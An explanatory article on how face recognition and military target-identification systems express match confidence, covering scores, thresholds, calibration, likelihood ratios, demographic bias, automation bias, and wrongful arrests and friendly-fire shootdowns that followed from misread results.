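# How to Report a Machine's Identification Confidence to People Who Make Irreversible Decisions

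## What does an identification system tell the person who must decide?

An identification system compares two samples, such as two photographs of a face or two fingerprints, and reports how alike they are. Military systems similarly compare a flying object's radar track with descriptions of known threats. Police forces use such systems to find suspects, border agencies to check travellers, and air-defence crews to tell a missile from an aircraft. A person usually makes the final decision. The system gives that person a number, a ranked list of faces or a symbol on a screen, and how much they rely on it matters most when the action can't be undone.

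*Facial Recognition Technology* (National Academies, 2024) reports that the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the right person in 99.9 per cent of searches through police photographs of 12 million people, provided that the pictures came from standard, cooperative photography. In a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put the success rate of a recent leading algorithm at 100 per cent, on condition that the photograph is fairly clear, unmanipulated and not too old, and that the person is in the database. But an officer who starts from a picture of a stranger usually cannot know whether the stranger is in the database.

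### A police face search, from picture to arrest

Suppose a doorbell camera films a man attacking somebody in the street. In England and Wales, according to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), investigators send a still from the footage to a specially trained operator. This image of the unknown person is called the *probe*. The operator searches a *gallery*, a database of known people, which here is the Police National Database. The government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the database's algorithm reports that the gallery holds about 19 million custody photographs and receives around 25,000 searches a month.

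People shape the result before and after the algorithm runs. Clare Garvie, a researcher who advises defence lawyers on police face recognition, listed six human steps in a 2019 affidavit available from NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers: choosing the probe, choosing the gallery, editing the probe, choosing the algorithm, interpreting the output and looking for confirmation. Editing can seriously distort the result, because if an analyst patches a poor image with features from another person's photograph, the algorithm cannot separate the two faces.

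The algorithm works in three stages. First, a detector finds the face and may rotate and resize it. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a set of numbers that should be nearly the same for any two photographs of the same person. Finally, a comparator compares the probe's template with one from the gallery and produces a *match score*, a single number that measures how similar they are.

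The developer of an identification system chooses the scale of its match scores, and a score is not in itself a probability that the two pictures show the same person. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An Idemia algorithm from 2024 gave them a score of 6803.72 and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 gave them 0.4118, and both scores counted as strong matches. An NEC algorithm from 2014 gave them 0.562, which counted as a failure to match even though it is a higher number than Paravision's. Some police systems show the score as a percentage, which is easier to read but also easier to misread. Garvie warns in an affidavit that 99 per cent beside a defendant's photograph does not mean a 99 per cent chance that he is the man in the probe image.

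The search returns a *candidate list*, which ranks gallery entries by score for a person to review. The length of the list depends on local settings. The FBI's system returned between 2 and 50 photographs, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *FACE Recognition Technology* (2016), while Garvie reports that the New York police system returned 200 or more. In one case from another police department, the person eventually charged had ranked 319th on the list.

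A search can return an empty list only if the system has a *threshold*, a score above which it declares a match. Without one, the search fills its list with the nearest faces it has, even if the man in the probe has never been in custody. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), testers ran 3,914 searches for people who were absent from a gallery of about 180,000 images. The top-ranked candidates, all wrong, scored between 1077 and 3051. In 3,513 searches for people who were present, the right face always came first and scored at least 3981. Any threshold between 3051 and 3981 would therefore have produced no false matches and no misses. But most of the test photographs were sharp and well posed, and the laboratory noted that scores shift with image quality, so there may not be such a gap for dark frames from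 a doorbell camera.

The operator now looks at the faces and decides whether any of them is the man in the probe. If so, an investigating officer looks again and seeks other evidence. According to the *Summary*, British police treat the result as intelligence, not evidence, and make no decision on it alone. Garvie (2023) writes that most US agencies have a similar rule, under which a match is a lead for investigators and does not amount to probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Privacy Policy* (2022) requires a notice to that effect with each result. Practice can differ. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes arrests of the wrong people after police treated candidates as probable cause.

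An officer who reads a notice like Indiana's learns what the match is not, but doesn't learn whether it is strong or weak. The score, the rank and the history of edits can all be lost before the officer receives the name.

### The passport gate and the missile battery

Searching a gallery for an unknown person is a *one-to-many* comparison. A passport gate normally makes a *one-to-one* comparison. The traveller claims an identity, and the system checks the live face against the single photograph in the passport. The answer is yes or no, and an officer can ask for more documents if something looks wrong. People are poor at this task, so help from a machine is welcome. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites error rates of 20 to 30 per cent for ordinary people comparing unfamiliar faces in good laboratory conditions, and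 processing targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. US border officers also make one-to-many comparisons, checking travellers against a gallery of the passengers they expect at that airport that day (Congressional Research Service, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2026).

An air-defence operator has less information. The computer sorts each track into a class, such as aircraft or missile, by its flight profile and other features, and the operator sees the class. On 22 March 2003 a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both men aboard. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer,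 and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its aircrew did not know about. The Patriot computer already counted a missing reply among the signs of a hostile missile, so the Patriot crew's check partly repeated evidence the computer had used to assign the symbol. The computer's criteria were also very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A symbol alone does not show whether a track fits such criteria closely or barely.

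This kind of mistake happened again in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy jets and hit one. The ship had identified a jet as an anti-ship missile, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Task & Purpose reported that investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", whereas the British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement.

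### Four outcomes, and what a confidence figure can be good at

Every declared match or non-match is either right or wrong, which gives four cases. The last column applies to a police search of old footage.

| Outcome | System's answer | Truth | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True match (true positive) | Match | Same person | No one wrongly |
| False match (false positive) | Match | Different people | The person in the gallery, who may become a suspect |
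| Miss (false negative) | No match | Same person | The victim and the police, who lose a lead |
| Correct rejection (true negative) | No match | Different people | No one |

A system makes a *false match* when it identifies two different people as the same person, and a *miss* when it fails to recognise the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses, and the police must choose where to set it. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a low threshold of 2010 produced a false match in 5 per cent of the searches for absent people, and a high threshold of 7727 missed 5 per cent of the true matches.

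The confidence figures a system attaches to its matches can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is agreement between the stated confidence and the share of matches that prove correct. *Discrimination* is how well the figures separate true matches from false ones, whatever their exact values. If a system gives ten matches a confidence of 90 per cent each and nine prove correct, its calibration on those ten is perfect. But it shows no discrimination on them, because the false match has the same figure as the rest and the officer cannot use the figure to find it.

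If a system reports 90 per cent for each of five true matches and 80 per cent for each of five false ones, its discrimination is perfect, because a threshold of 85 would separate the two groups without error. But its calibration is very poor, because an officer who took the 80s at face value would expect four in five of those matches to be true when all of them are false. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination, because with enough known cases somebody can work out more accurate percentages for the same scores. Changing the percentages can't separate true matches from false ones if the system gives them the same score.

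The officer would most like to know the probability that this is the man, called the *posterior probability*. Bayes' rule calculates it from a base rate and a likelihood ratio. The *base rate* is how often the person the system presents is the one sought, before anyone considers the match. It is presumably high at a passport gate, since most travellers carry their own passports, but may be low in a search for a stranger. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the two samples come from the same person than if they come from different people. A match score, as it stands, does not provide either number.

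### Acts that nobody can take back

An act is irreversible in practice when the harm is complete before the person who decided can learn of the error. Death is the clearest example. Jail is partly reversible, because a state can release a prisoner and pay compensation but cannot give back the months. If detectives interview the wrong person, they can drop the matter, and that person has lost an afternoon. Irreversibility therefore depends on the act, not the machine's answer, and the same match might justify an interview but fall far short of justifying an arrest.

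A reversible step also tends to bring in new evidence. A man questioned by police, for example, may have an alibi. Firing a missile removes the chance to act on new evidence. In the Tornado case, the Ministry of Defence inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew on the ground had held fire. But waiting was also risky, because if the symbol had been correct, the incoming missile might have killed the crew, which would have been just as irreversible. A miss in a police search is usually less final, though a violent man who stays free may attack again.

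People who make these decisions get few chances to learn from their errors, because errors are rare and are discovered late or never. Live face recognition, in which street cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, is a favourable case, because an officer who stops the wrong person can often find out on the spot. Even so, POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reported in 2026 that the Metropolitan Police's cameras had raised 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct. With only ten false alerts across the whole force in a year, most officers have none to learn from. In a search of old footage, a false match may take months to discover, and an operator who passes over the right face hears nothing more about it, so a careless operator could appear as successful as a careful one for years.

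These conditions encourage *automation bias*, which means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Exercises could show operators the machine errors that they don't see in ordinary work. The Patriot crews' training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had not focused on identifying false alarms.

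### Why compare a machine with a witness?

Police relied on eyewitnesses, who are fallible, long before they had algorithms. Psychologists have studied for decades how witnesses become confident, how police record that confidence and how far other people believe it. An officer with a match on the screen faces a problem much like that of a juror listening to a witness, with two important differences. First, a witness's memory changes with time and retelling, while an algorithm returns the same score for the same inputs every time. Second, a police lineup contains one *suspect*, the person the police think did it, among *fillers*, whom the police know to be innocent, so a witness who picks a filler has made a visible mistake. A candidate list has no fillers, so a wrong choice from it looks just like a right one. Lineup research also deals with *confidence inflation*, a rise in expressed certainty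 without new evidence of identity to justify it, as when a hesitant witness grows sure after a detective's praise. An unchanged score can't inflate this way, so if certainty about a machine match grows between the search and the arrest without new evidence, the people who handled the match have added it.

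## What happened when police acted on false matches?

Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, spent a night in jail in August 2024 for a crime someone else had committed more than 300 miles away. The investigating officer had received a face match with a percentage attached, and he included both in his application for an arrest warrant. The fullest account of the case is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a private firm filed for Dillon that July. It gives only Dillon's side of the lawsuit. Some passages quote police records, while others are marked "upon information and belief", which lawyers use for claims they believe but cannot yet prove.

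### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She refused and phoned her mother, and he walked out. The next morning a police officer watched the surveillance footage and took two photographs with his mobile phone. The ACLU alleges that he photographed the computer screen and that these pictures, which show the man's face partly in shadow and turned from the camera, later served as the probe.

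The restaurant's manager told the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, that she knew the man as a regular customer. O'Connell searched local booking photographs without success, and in late November he sent the pictures to neighbouring agencies. James Walters, a sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, replied by email on 15 December. O'Connell wrote in his notes that a face recognition program had "revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon".

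It is unclear what the 93 measured. The complaint quotes O'Connell's notes rather than the email, so the wording could be either man's. The June version of the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) described the sheriff's office as using FACES, a face database that the sheriff of Pinellas County runs for police across the state. The July version lists FACES among the systems available to the office but does not identify which one produced the match. The ACLU also alleges that Walters did not mention the number of other candidates, their scores or the poor quality of the picture, or warn that the result was only a lead.

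O'Connell called Dillon that afternoon. Dillon recalls O'Connell saying he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was "convinced it was you". Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The ACLU says O'Connell never recorded the call in the case file.

On 10 January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. She chose Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". But the software had picked Dillon because he looked like the man in the footage, so a witness who remembered that man was likely to pick him too, whether or not he was guilty. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. Two days later a crime analyst reported that number-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the crime or the days either side. This was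 weak evidence on its own, because he could have travelled in another car, but unlike the manager's choice it did not depend on his face.

The investigation then stopped for six months, according to the ACLU. On 31 July O'Connell applied for a warrant, citing the "93% match" and the manager's choice. He left out the phone call, the number-plate search, the distance to Dillon's home and the manager's remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day, and a sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at his home on 26 August. Dillon paid $1,500 and pledged the title to his truck to get out the next day. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October.

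The lawsuit argues, as Garvie does, that such a percentage is not a probability of identity, and adds that an officer has "no frame of reference" for what it does mean. This seems right, and the confusion matters because a real 93 per cent probability that Dillon was the man would have been strong grounds for arrest. But O'Connell could have seen the problem with his case without understanding the score. A regular customer of a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach is unlikely to live 300 miles away. The man in the footage also seems to have ordered by phone or online, so McDonald's may have had his account details, which the ACLU believes the police never requested.

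The agencies involved dispute who was at fault. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) reports that two witnesses picked Dillon's photograph and that the police denied the match was the only reason for the arrest. The complaint mentions only the manager. The Pinellas sheriff's office, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), said that face recognition results are "never 'matches'" and that any officer who makes an arrest based on one is liable. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if anyone brought him a face recognition hit as probable cause, he would probably kick them out of his office. If O'Connell's notes are accurate, Waters's own sergeant called the result a match. Jacksonville Beach police pointed to the state prosecutors who review warrant requests.

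The ACLU describes two other cases involving Waters's office. In 2015 its detectives searched FACES with a poor photograph of the suspect in a $50 crack cocaine deal. The system assigned low confidence to its result, but an analyst sent officers the photograph and criminal history of one candidate, Willie Allen Lynch, and presented him as the likely culprit. She later testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked. Lynch maintained that the match was false. In 2026 the office described another result as an "85% match" and showed the victim of a car theft a lineup that included the candidate, Jalil Richardson. He spent nearly three months in jail, though the ACLU says he was at work 400 miles away when the theft occurred.

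### Three more arrests

Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, lost far more time than Dillon. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake US army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in April and May 2025. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that face recognition software returned Lipps as a possible match, with no score mentioned, and that she then faced eight felony charges. Bank records, which her lawyer produced months after her arrest, showed that she had been more than 1,200 miles away. The police could presumably have sought those records before the arrest.

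US Marshals arrested her in July 2025, and she spent 108 days in a Tennessee county jail before officers took her to North Dakota. She left custody there on 24 December. Her whole detention lasted between 146 and 176 days, depending on when in July she was arrested. Reports that give 108 days leave out her time in North Dakota, and those that give six months slightly exaggerate the total. She lost her home, car and dog because she couldn't pay her bills.

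Lipps sued the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, in September 2026. Her lawsuit alleges that Heck knew she lived in Tennessee and did not fit the description of the woman on camera. It also alleges that the probe image was the photograph on the fake card, not a frame from the surveillance footage, and that Heck did not disclose this. If that is true, even a correct match could only have shown whose picture was on the card, not who was in the bank.

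Alvi Choudhury's solicitor, Gould, describes his case in England in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*. Thames Valley Police were looking for a burglar in Milton Keynes and obtained a match between a camera still and a custody photograph of Choudhury, taken more than four years earlier after a previous wrongful arrest. Choudhury had no convictions and lived in Southampton, over 100 miles from the burglary. Hampshire Police arrested him at Thames Valley's request, and he spent almost ten hours in custody. According to Gould, the officers who came to interview him quickly agreed that he was not the man in the camera still.

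Choudhury was therefore cleared because his face differed from the one in the still, and any officer could have compared the two before arresting him. Gould thinks the officers who reviewed the match saw two Asian men and overlooked the differences between them. He also cites Home Office test results, published in December 2025, in which searches produced false positives for 5.3 per cent of Asian men and for no white men.

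According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in 2024 after face recognition pointed to him in a fraudulent cheque investigation in Florence, Kentucky. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. Osorio alleges that the detective, Ryan Kilmer, relied on the match alone. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. A federal judge has ruled on part of the argument and allowed the suit to proceed.

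On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. He held that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that somebody has committed a crime. He also found "good reason" to think that no warrant would have followed if Kilmer had fully explained how he arrived at Osorio's name. The judge declined at this stage to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law.

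Meredith has not found that Kilmer relied on the match alone, and Kilmer may still win. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Other federal courts are also free to disagree with the ruling, because a district judge's decision does not bind them. Even so, detectives now have a federal judge's warning that a face match alone cannot justify an arrest.

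### "Only an investigative lead"

Most of the police forces in these cases already had a rule that a match is only an investigative lead, which should have prevented the arrests. Gould cites national guidance to this effect from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. Florence had a similar policy, according to Osorio's complaint, and a written order in Jacksonville Beach describes results as "strictly investigative leads". Fargo may be the exception, since Lipps alleges that its police had no policy or training on face recognition.

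The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) shows how often American officers have ignored the rule. Its reporters identified 75 police departments that use face recognition, 40 of which shared records of cases that led to arrests. Records from 17 of those departments lacked the detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report described an unsupported result as a "100% match". In another, police wrote that they had used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief. The reporters do not say whether the 100% figure came from the software or the officer, but a prosecutor would not take either phrase to mean that the result was only a lead.

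One weakness of the rule is that it doesn't define the further evidence it requires. The Jacksonville Beach order directs officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination", and the ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably take a photo lineup to be such a determination. Some departments told the Post that officers can judge for themselves whether two photographs show the same person. The prosecutor for Florence, Louis Kelly, said officers must be allowed to use "common sense". But a detective who compares the two faces is largely repeating the software's comparison. If the software matched an innocent man because he resembles the culprit, the detective will probably see the resemblance too.

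Records of where a person was, by contrast, do not depend on what he looks like. They could have cleared Dillon, Lipps and Osorio, and Choudhury's address should at least have made the police hesitate. After a settlement with Robert Williams, whom its officers wrongly arrested in 2020, Detroit no longer lets police seek a warrant based only on a face match and a photo lineup. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law.

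The rule also fails when the warning does not reach the person who decides. A judge who signs a warrant depends on what the officer writes, and may never learn that the identification began with a face recognition search. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, describe how this happened to Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the fraudster to a list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one county that face recognition software had identified her, but told police in two other counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as her. Officers there could easily have thought that someone who knew her had identified her. The detectives compared the photographs, thought the two women looked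 alike and applied for warrants without telling the court about the software.

### How many wrongful arrests?

The latest count, from the ACLU's complaint of 13 July 2026, is 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States in which police relied on an incorrect face recognition result. Yu and Wessler counted 14 in the spring, and the difference is Richardson's arrest. Neither list includes Osorio, though his case seems to fit the definition and would bring the total to 16.

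In 2025, the Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests, using a slightly different definition. It included Jason Vernau, who spent three days in jail in Miami after police matched him to a man on a bank's surveillance video. The match was correct, but the bank had sent police footage of the wrong customer. Vernau had been there that day to cash a legitimate cheque. The ACLU leaves him out, presumably because the software made no error. A more accurate algorithm would not have helped him, because the mistake was assuming that the man in the video was the thief.

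The ACLU's list also includes people whom a private party had identified. Jason Killinger was arrested in Reno, Nevada, after a match by a casino (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance*). A count of only the searches that police ran would leave out both Killinger and Kimberlee Williams.

Whichever definition is used, these figures cannot show how often face recognition leads police to the wrong person, because nobody knows how many arrests nationwide followed a match or what share of them were mistaken. Most American departments do not have to report their use of the technology, and the Post found that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure to the public. Correct uses are missing from the record too. Police credit face recognition with helping to solve many difficult cases, including the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, where investigators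 supported it with location data and social media posts and obtained more than 1,200 convictions.

The known errors are probably also a biased sample. Dillon, Lipps and Kimberlee Williams all lived hundreds of miles from the crime, which made their innocence unusually easy to show. A false match to someone who lives two streets away and spent the evening alone might never come to light, because that person has no such proof.

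Police in the St. Louis area arrested Christopher Gatlin in 2021 for an assault on a train platform, after a facial recognition search with a blurred image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. They first approached him eight months after the attack, when he could no longer be sure where he had been that day. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. The victim, who had a brain injury from the assault, had picked Gatlin's photograph from a lineup, but a body-camera recording showed that a detective had steered the choice. Gatlin's lawyers learned of the recording only months after his arrest, when an officer happened to mention it under questioning. A judge threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the case in March 2024.

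## What does a match score measure?

The "93%" in the warrant application for Robert Dillon could have been a similarity score, a percentage the vendor derived from such a score, or the probability that Dillon was the man in the footage. A judge would want the probability, but a face recognition system measures similarity, and it can't calculate that probability from two pictures alone. A laboratory can work out how strongly a given score supports a match if it has tested the system on many pairs of photographs and knows which pairs show the same person.

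### From a photograph to a number

Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, tested four similar face recognition networks. Each turns a face image of 112 by 112 pixels into a template, a vector of 512 numbers. No single number represents a simple feature such as the width of the nose. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), developers train such networks on pairs of photographs, adjusting tens of millions of internal settings so that the match score goes up when a pair shows the same person and down when it doesn't.

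*Cosine similarity* can compare vectors from any of the four networks. It treats each vector as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have two numbers each instead of 512. Multiplying their matching entries and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Each arrow has a length of 5, so the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

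Whether a score is high depends on the network. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) used the AdaFace network to search galleries of good, mugshot-style photographs. The threshold that best separated people in the gallery from people outside it lay between 0.46 and 0.52. On that scale, 0.55 would pass, though it looks mediocre, and 0.93 would be an extremely strong match. Other systems report the distance between two vectors, so a lower number means a closer match, and 0.93 is better than 0.99.

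The American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition software at its default match threshold of 80 per cent, and it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that 80 per cent was meant for uses such as finding celebrities on social media, and that its documentation recommended 99 per cent for police work. The gallery presumably contained no members of Congress, in which case every match was bound to be wrong, whatever the percentage. For a vendor's score of 93 per cent to be a real probability of identity, it would have to take account of facts outside the two pictures, such as how likely the man is to be in the gallery.

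### Thresholds

A system's owner chooses its threshold, and Grother treats that choice as a matter of policy. A police search makes far more comparisons than a passport gate, so it has many more chances to find a stranger who scores highly. It therefore needs a higher threshold to keep the risk of a false match the same, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026). If a threshold lets through one in a million comparisons between different people, a single search of the 19 million custody photographs on Britain's Police National Database would produce about 19 false matches.

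A search without a threshold always ranks somebody first. Grother notes that if the person in the probe is not in the database, the algorithm's false alarm rate is 100 per cent, and only the human reviewer can prevent a false match. He also shows that an operator can end up in nearly the same position by lowering a threshold. In his illustration, a search with a threshold of 45 returns nothing. The operator lowers it to 42 and gets two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. An officer who receives one of those names won't know that the first search returned nothing unless the operator mentions it.

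### How accurate are the best systems now?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms by setting a threshold that allows a fixed rate of false matches, then counting the misses. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best algorithm as of 30 March 2026 missed one true match in 500 in one-to-one comparisons of mugshots, with the threshold set to allow one false match in a million. In searches of 1.6 million mugshots, the best result from 2025 was one miss in 2,000, and about one in 300 searches for people who weren't in the set returned a false match.

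These are good photographs of people facing a camera. When NIST used the algorithm that did best on mugshots to search a gallery of visa photographs for people pictured at a kiosk, misses rose about 18-fold, to roughly one in 30.

Recognising faces in video is harder still, although it has improved a great deal. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on footage of moving people. The miss rate fell from 9 per cent to nearly zero at a boarding gate, and from 26 per cent to 1 per cent in a public space with a mixture of professional and older cameras. In television footage of celebrities, whose heads were often turned well away from the camera, it fell from 62 per cent to 20 per cent. The galleries were small, with 480 to 48,000 people. In a separate long-range test, algorithms could still recognise cooperative people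 at 300 metres, but accuracy dropped sharply from 650 metres onwards.

None of these tests gives an error rate for a picture like the one in Dillon's case, which an officer allegedly took by pointing his phone at a screen. Researchers have no large collection of such images with known identities.

### From a score to a likelihood ratio

To turn a score into a likelihood ratio, forensic scientists find out how often the system gives that score to pairs of each kind. They gather photographs like those in the case, perhaps CCTV stills and custody photographs, and run the system on many pairs that show the same person and many that show different people. This produces two distributions of scores. They then divide the height of the same-person curve at the observed score by the height of the different-person curve:

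LR = f(score | same person) ÷ f(score | different people)

Here f is the probability density, roughly the share of pairs whose scores fall in a narrow band around the given score, divided by the band's width. The width is the same in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels out.

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory has 1,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs, and counts how many of each fall in each of four score bands.

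| Score | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17–0.19 | 2 (0.2%) | 10,000 (10%) | 0.02 |
| 0.27–0.29 | 20 (2%) | 2,000 (2%) | 1 |
| 0.37–0.39 | 50 (5%) | 250 (0.25%) | 20 |
| 0.47–0.49 | 60 (6%) | 30 (0.03%) | 200 |

If the two photographs in a case score 0.48, the likelihood ratio is 6 per cent divided by 0.03 per cent, or 200, which means the score is 200 times more probable if the photographs show the same person than if they show different people. A score of 0.28 is equally common in both groups, so it isn't evidence either way, while a score of 0.18 is evidence against a match. None of these ratios is the probability that the photographs show the same person, which also depends on the base rate.

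An officer who is told only that the system declared a match loses some of this information. Suppose the threshold is 0.47, and 700 of the same-person pairs and 50 of the different-person pairs score at least that high. A declared match then has a likelihood ratio of 70 per cent divided by 0.05 per cent, or 1,400. But a match with a score of 0.48, just above the threshold, has a likelihood ratio of only 200.

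### Fitting the curve and checking it

Counting pairs in bands stops working at very high scores, where there may be no different-person pairs at all and the ratio would be infinite. Laboratories therefore fit a curve to the known pairs. *Logistic regression* usually assumes that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio changes in a straight line with the score:

log LR = a + b × score

The software finds the values of a and b that best fit the data. This works with fairly few pairs, but gives wrong answers if the true relationship is curved. *Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means weaker evidence for a match. It pools neighbouring scores until the ratios rise in steps. It can fit a curve, but it needs more data and can produce infinite ratios at the ends of the score range.

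In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) used logistic regression and kept the likelihood ratios within limits the data could support. Geradts, who works at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, has seen courts become dissatisfied with verbal opinions and ask for the strength of the evidence. Speaker recognition moved in this direction earlier. According to *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013), NIST's 2012 evaluation required developers to submit likelihood ratios and no longer asked for yes-or-no decisions.

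A common measure of the quality of these ratios is the *log-likelihood-ratio cost*, or Cllr. Each same-person pair in a test incurs a penalty of log₂(1 + 1/LR), and each different-person pair a penalty of log₂(1 + LR). Cllr is the average of the mean penalties for the two groups. A perfect system would score 0, and a useless one that always reported a ratio of 1 would score 1. A ratio of 1,000 incurs a penalty of about 10 for a different-person pair but almost none for a same-person pair. Cllr therefore heavily penalizes confident errors, which seems right when the result may send somebody to jail.

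Researchers can also calculate the lowest Cllr that any recalibration of the same scores could achieve. That minimum reflects poor discrimination, and anything above it comes from poor calibration.

### When the photographs in the case are different

A likelihood ratio is less reliable the more the photographs used to calibrate it differ from those in the case. Pangelinan and colleagues set a threshold of 0.495 using good photographs, then reduced the probes to 14 by 14 pixels. At the same threshold, the system recognised fewer than 2 per cent of the people who were in the gallery. The best threshold for images that small was about 0.3. A laboratory that calibrated on sharp photographs would similarly undervalue a true match between blurred ones.

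In that experiment the old threshold still kept out the wrong faces, so the harm was lost leads. But Grother warns that very low resolution can raise the match scores between different people, and that turning the head away from the camera increases both false matches and misses. A laboratory can't safely guess which error a poor image will cause, so it needs to test the kind of image it has.

For very poor images, agreement between several networks may be more useful than any score. Pangelinan and colleagues ran each search on ten separately trained copies of AdaFace and accepted a result only if all ten ranked the same person first. With 14-pixel probes of people who were in the gallery, a unanimous choice was correct at least 97 per cent of the time. With a score threshold adjusted for the blur, the accepted face was correct only 66 to 84 per cent of the time. But the ten copies failed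 to agree on more than half of the people they should have found. When the person was not in the gallery, they agreed on a wrong face in 2 or 3 per cent of searches. The test used only photographs of Black men, with artificial blur, and the copies differed only in their random starting values, so it's hard to know how well this would work on real footage.

Two photographs of the same person are also less similar the more years separate them. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men when the gallery photograph dated from their early teens and the probe was taken ten years later. A laboratory that calibrates on pairs taken close together in time will tend to understate the evidence for a match when the custody photograph is old.

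Demographic differences are more worrying because they can make the evidence against an innocent person look stronger than it is. Geradts tested eight systems on images of 4,991 computer-generated people from 18 ancestry groups, using one calibration per system for all groups. On simulated CCTV and video, the likelihood ratios were too high for South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces, by a factor of about two for the worst-affected groups, and too low for European faces. The gap between the groups at the two extremes was more than fivefold. On passport photographs, error rates hardly differed between groups.

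Artificial faces are a weak basis for estimating the size of this effect. The image generator may make members of some groups look too much alike, and the gap was about half as large when Geradts used a second generator. He also checked two collections of real faces, and both gave ratios that were too high for Indian faces and too low for white ones. The gap between groups was roughly 6- to 15-fold in one collection and about twofold in the other, which had cleaner images. The direction of the bias therefore looks fairly reliable, at least for those two groups, but its size in a real case is unknown.

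NIST finds a similar pattern in false matches. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, among the ten best algorithms, the false match rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. Some of that gap may come from differences in cameras or from mislabelled photographs. The chief scientist of one leading company puts the difference between racial groups in practice at about 1.5 times.

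A single Cllr for the whole population hides these differences. Calibrating separately for each group didn't improve the overall Cllr in Geradts's test, and it would require the analyst to establish the suspect's ancestry and include it in the calculation. Geradts recommends that laboratories publish the results for each group and type of image.

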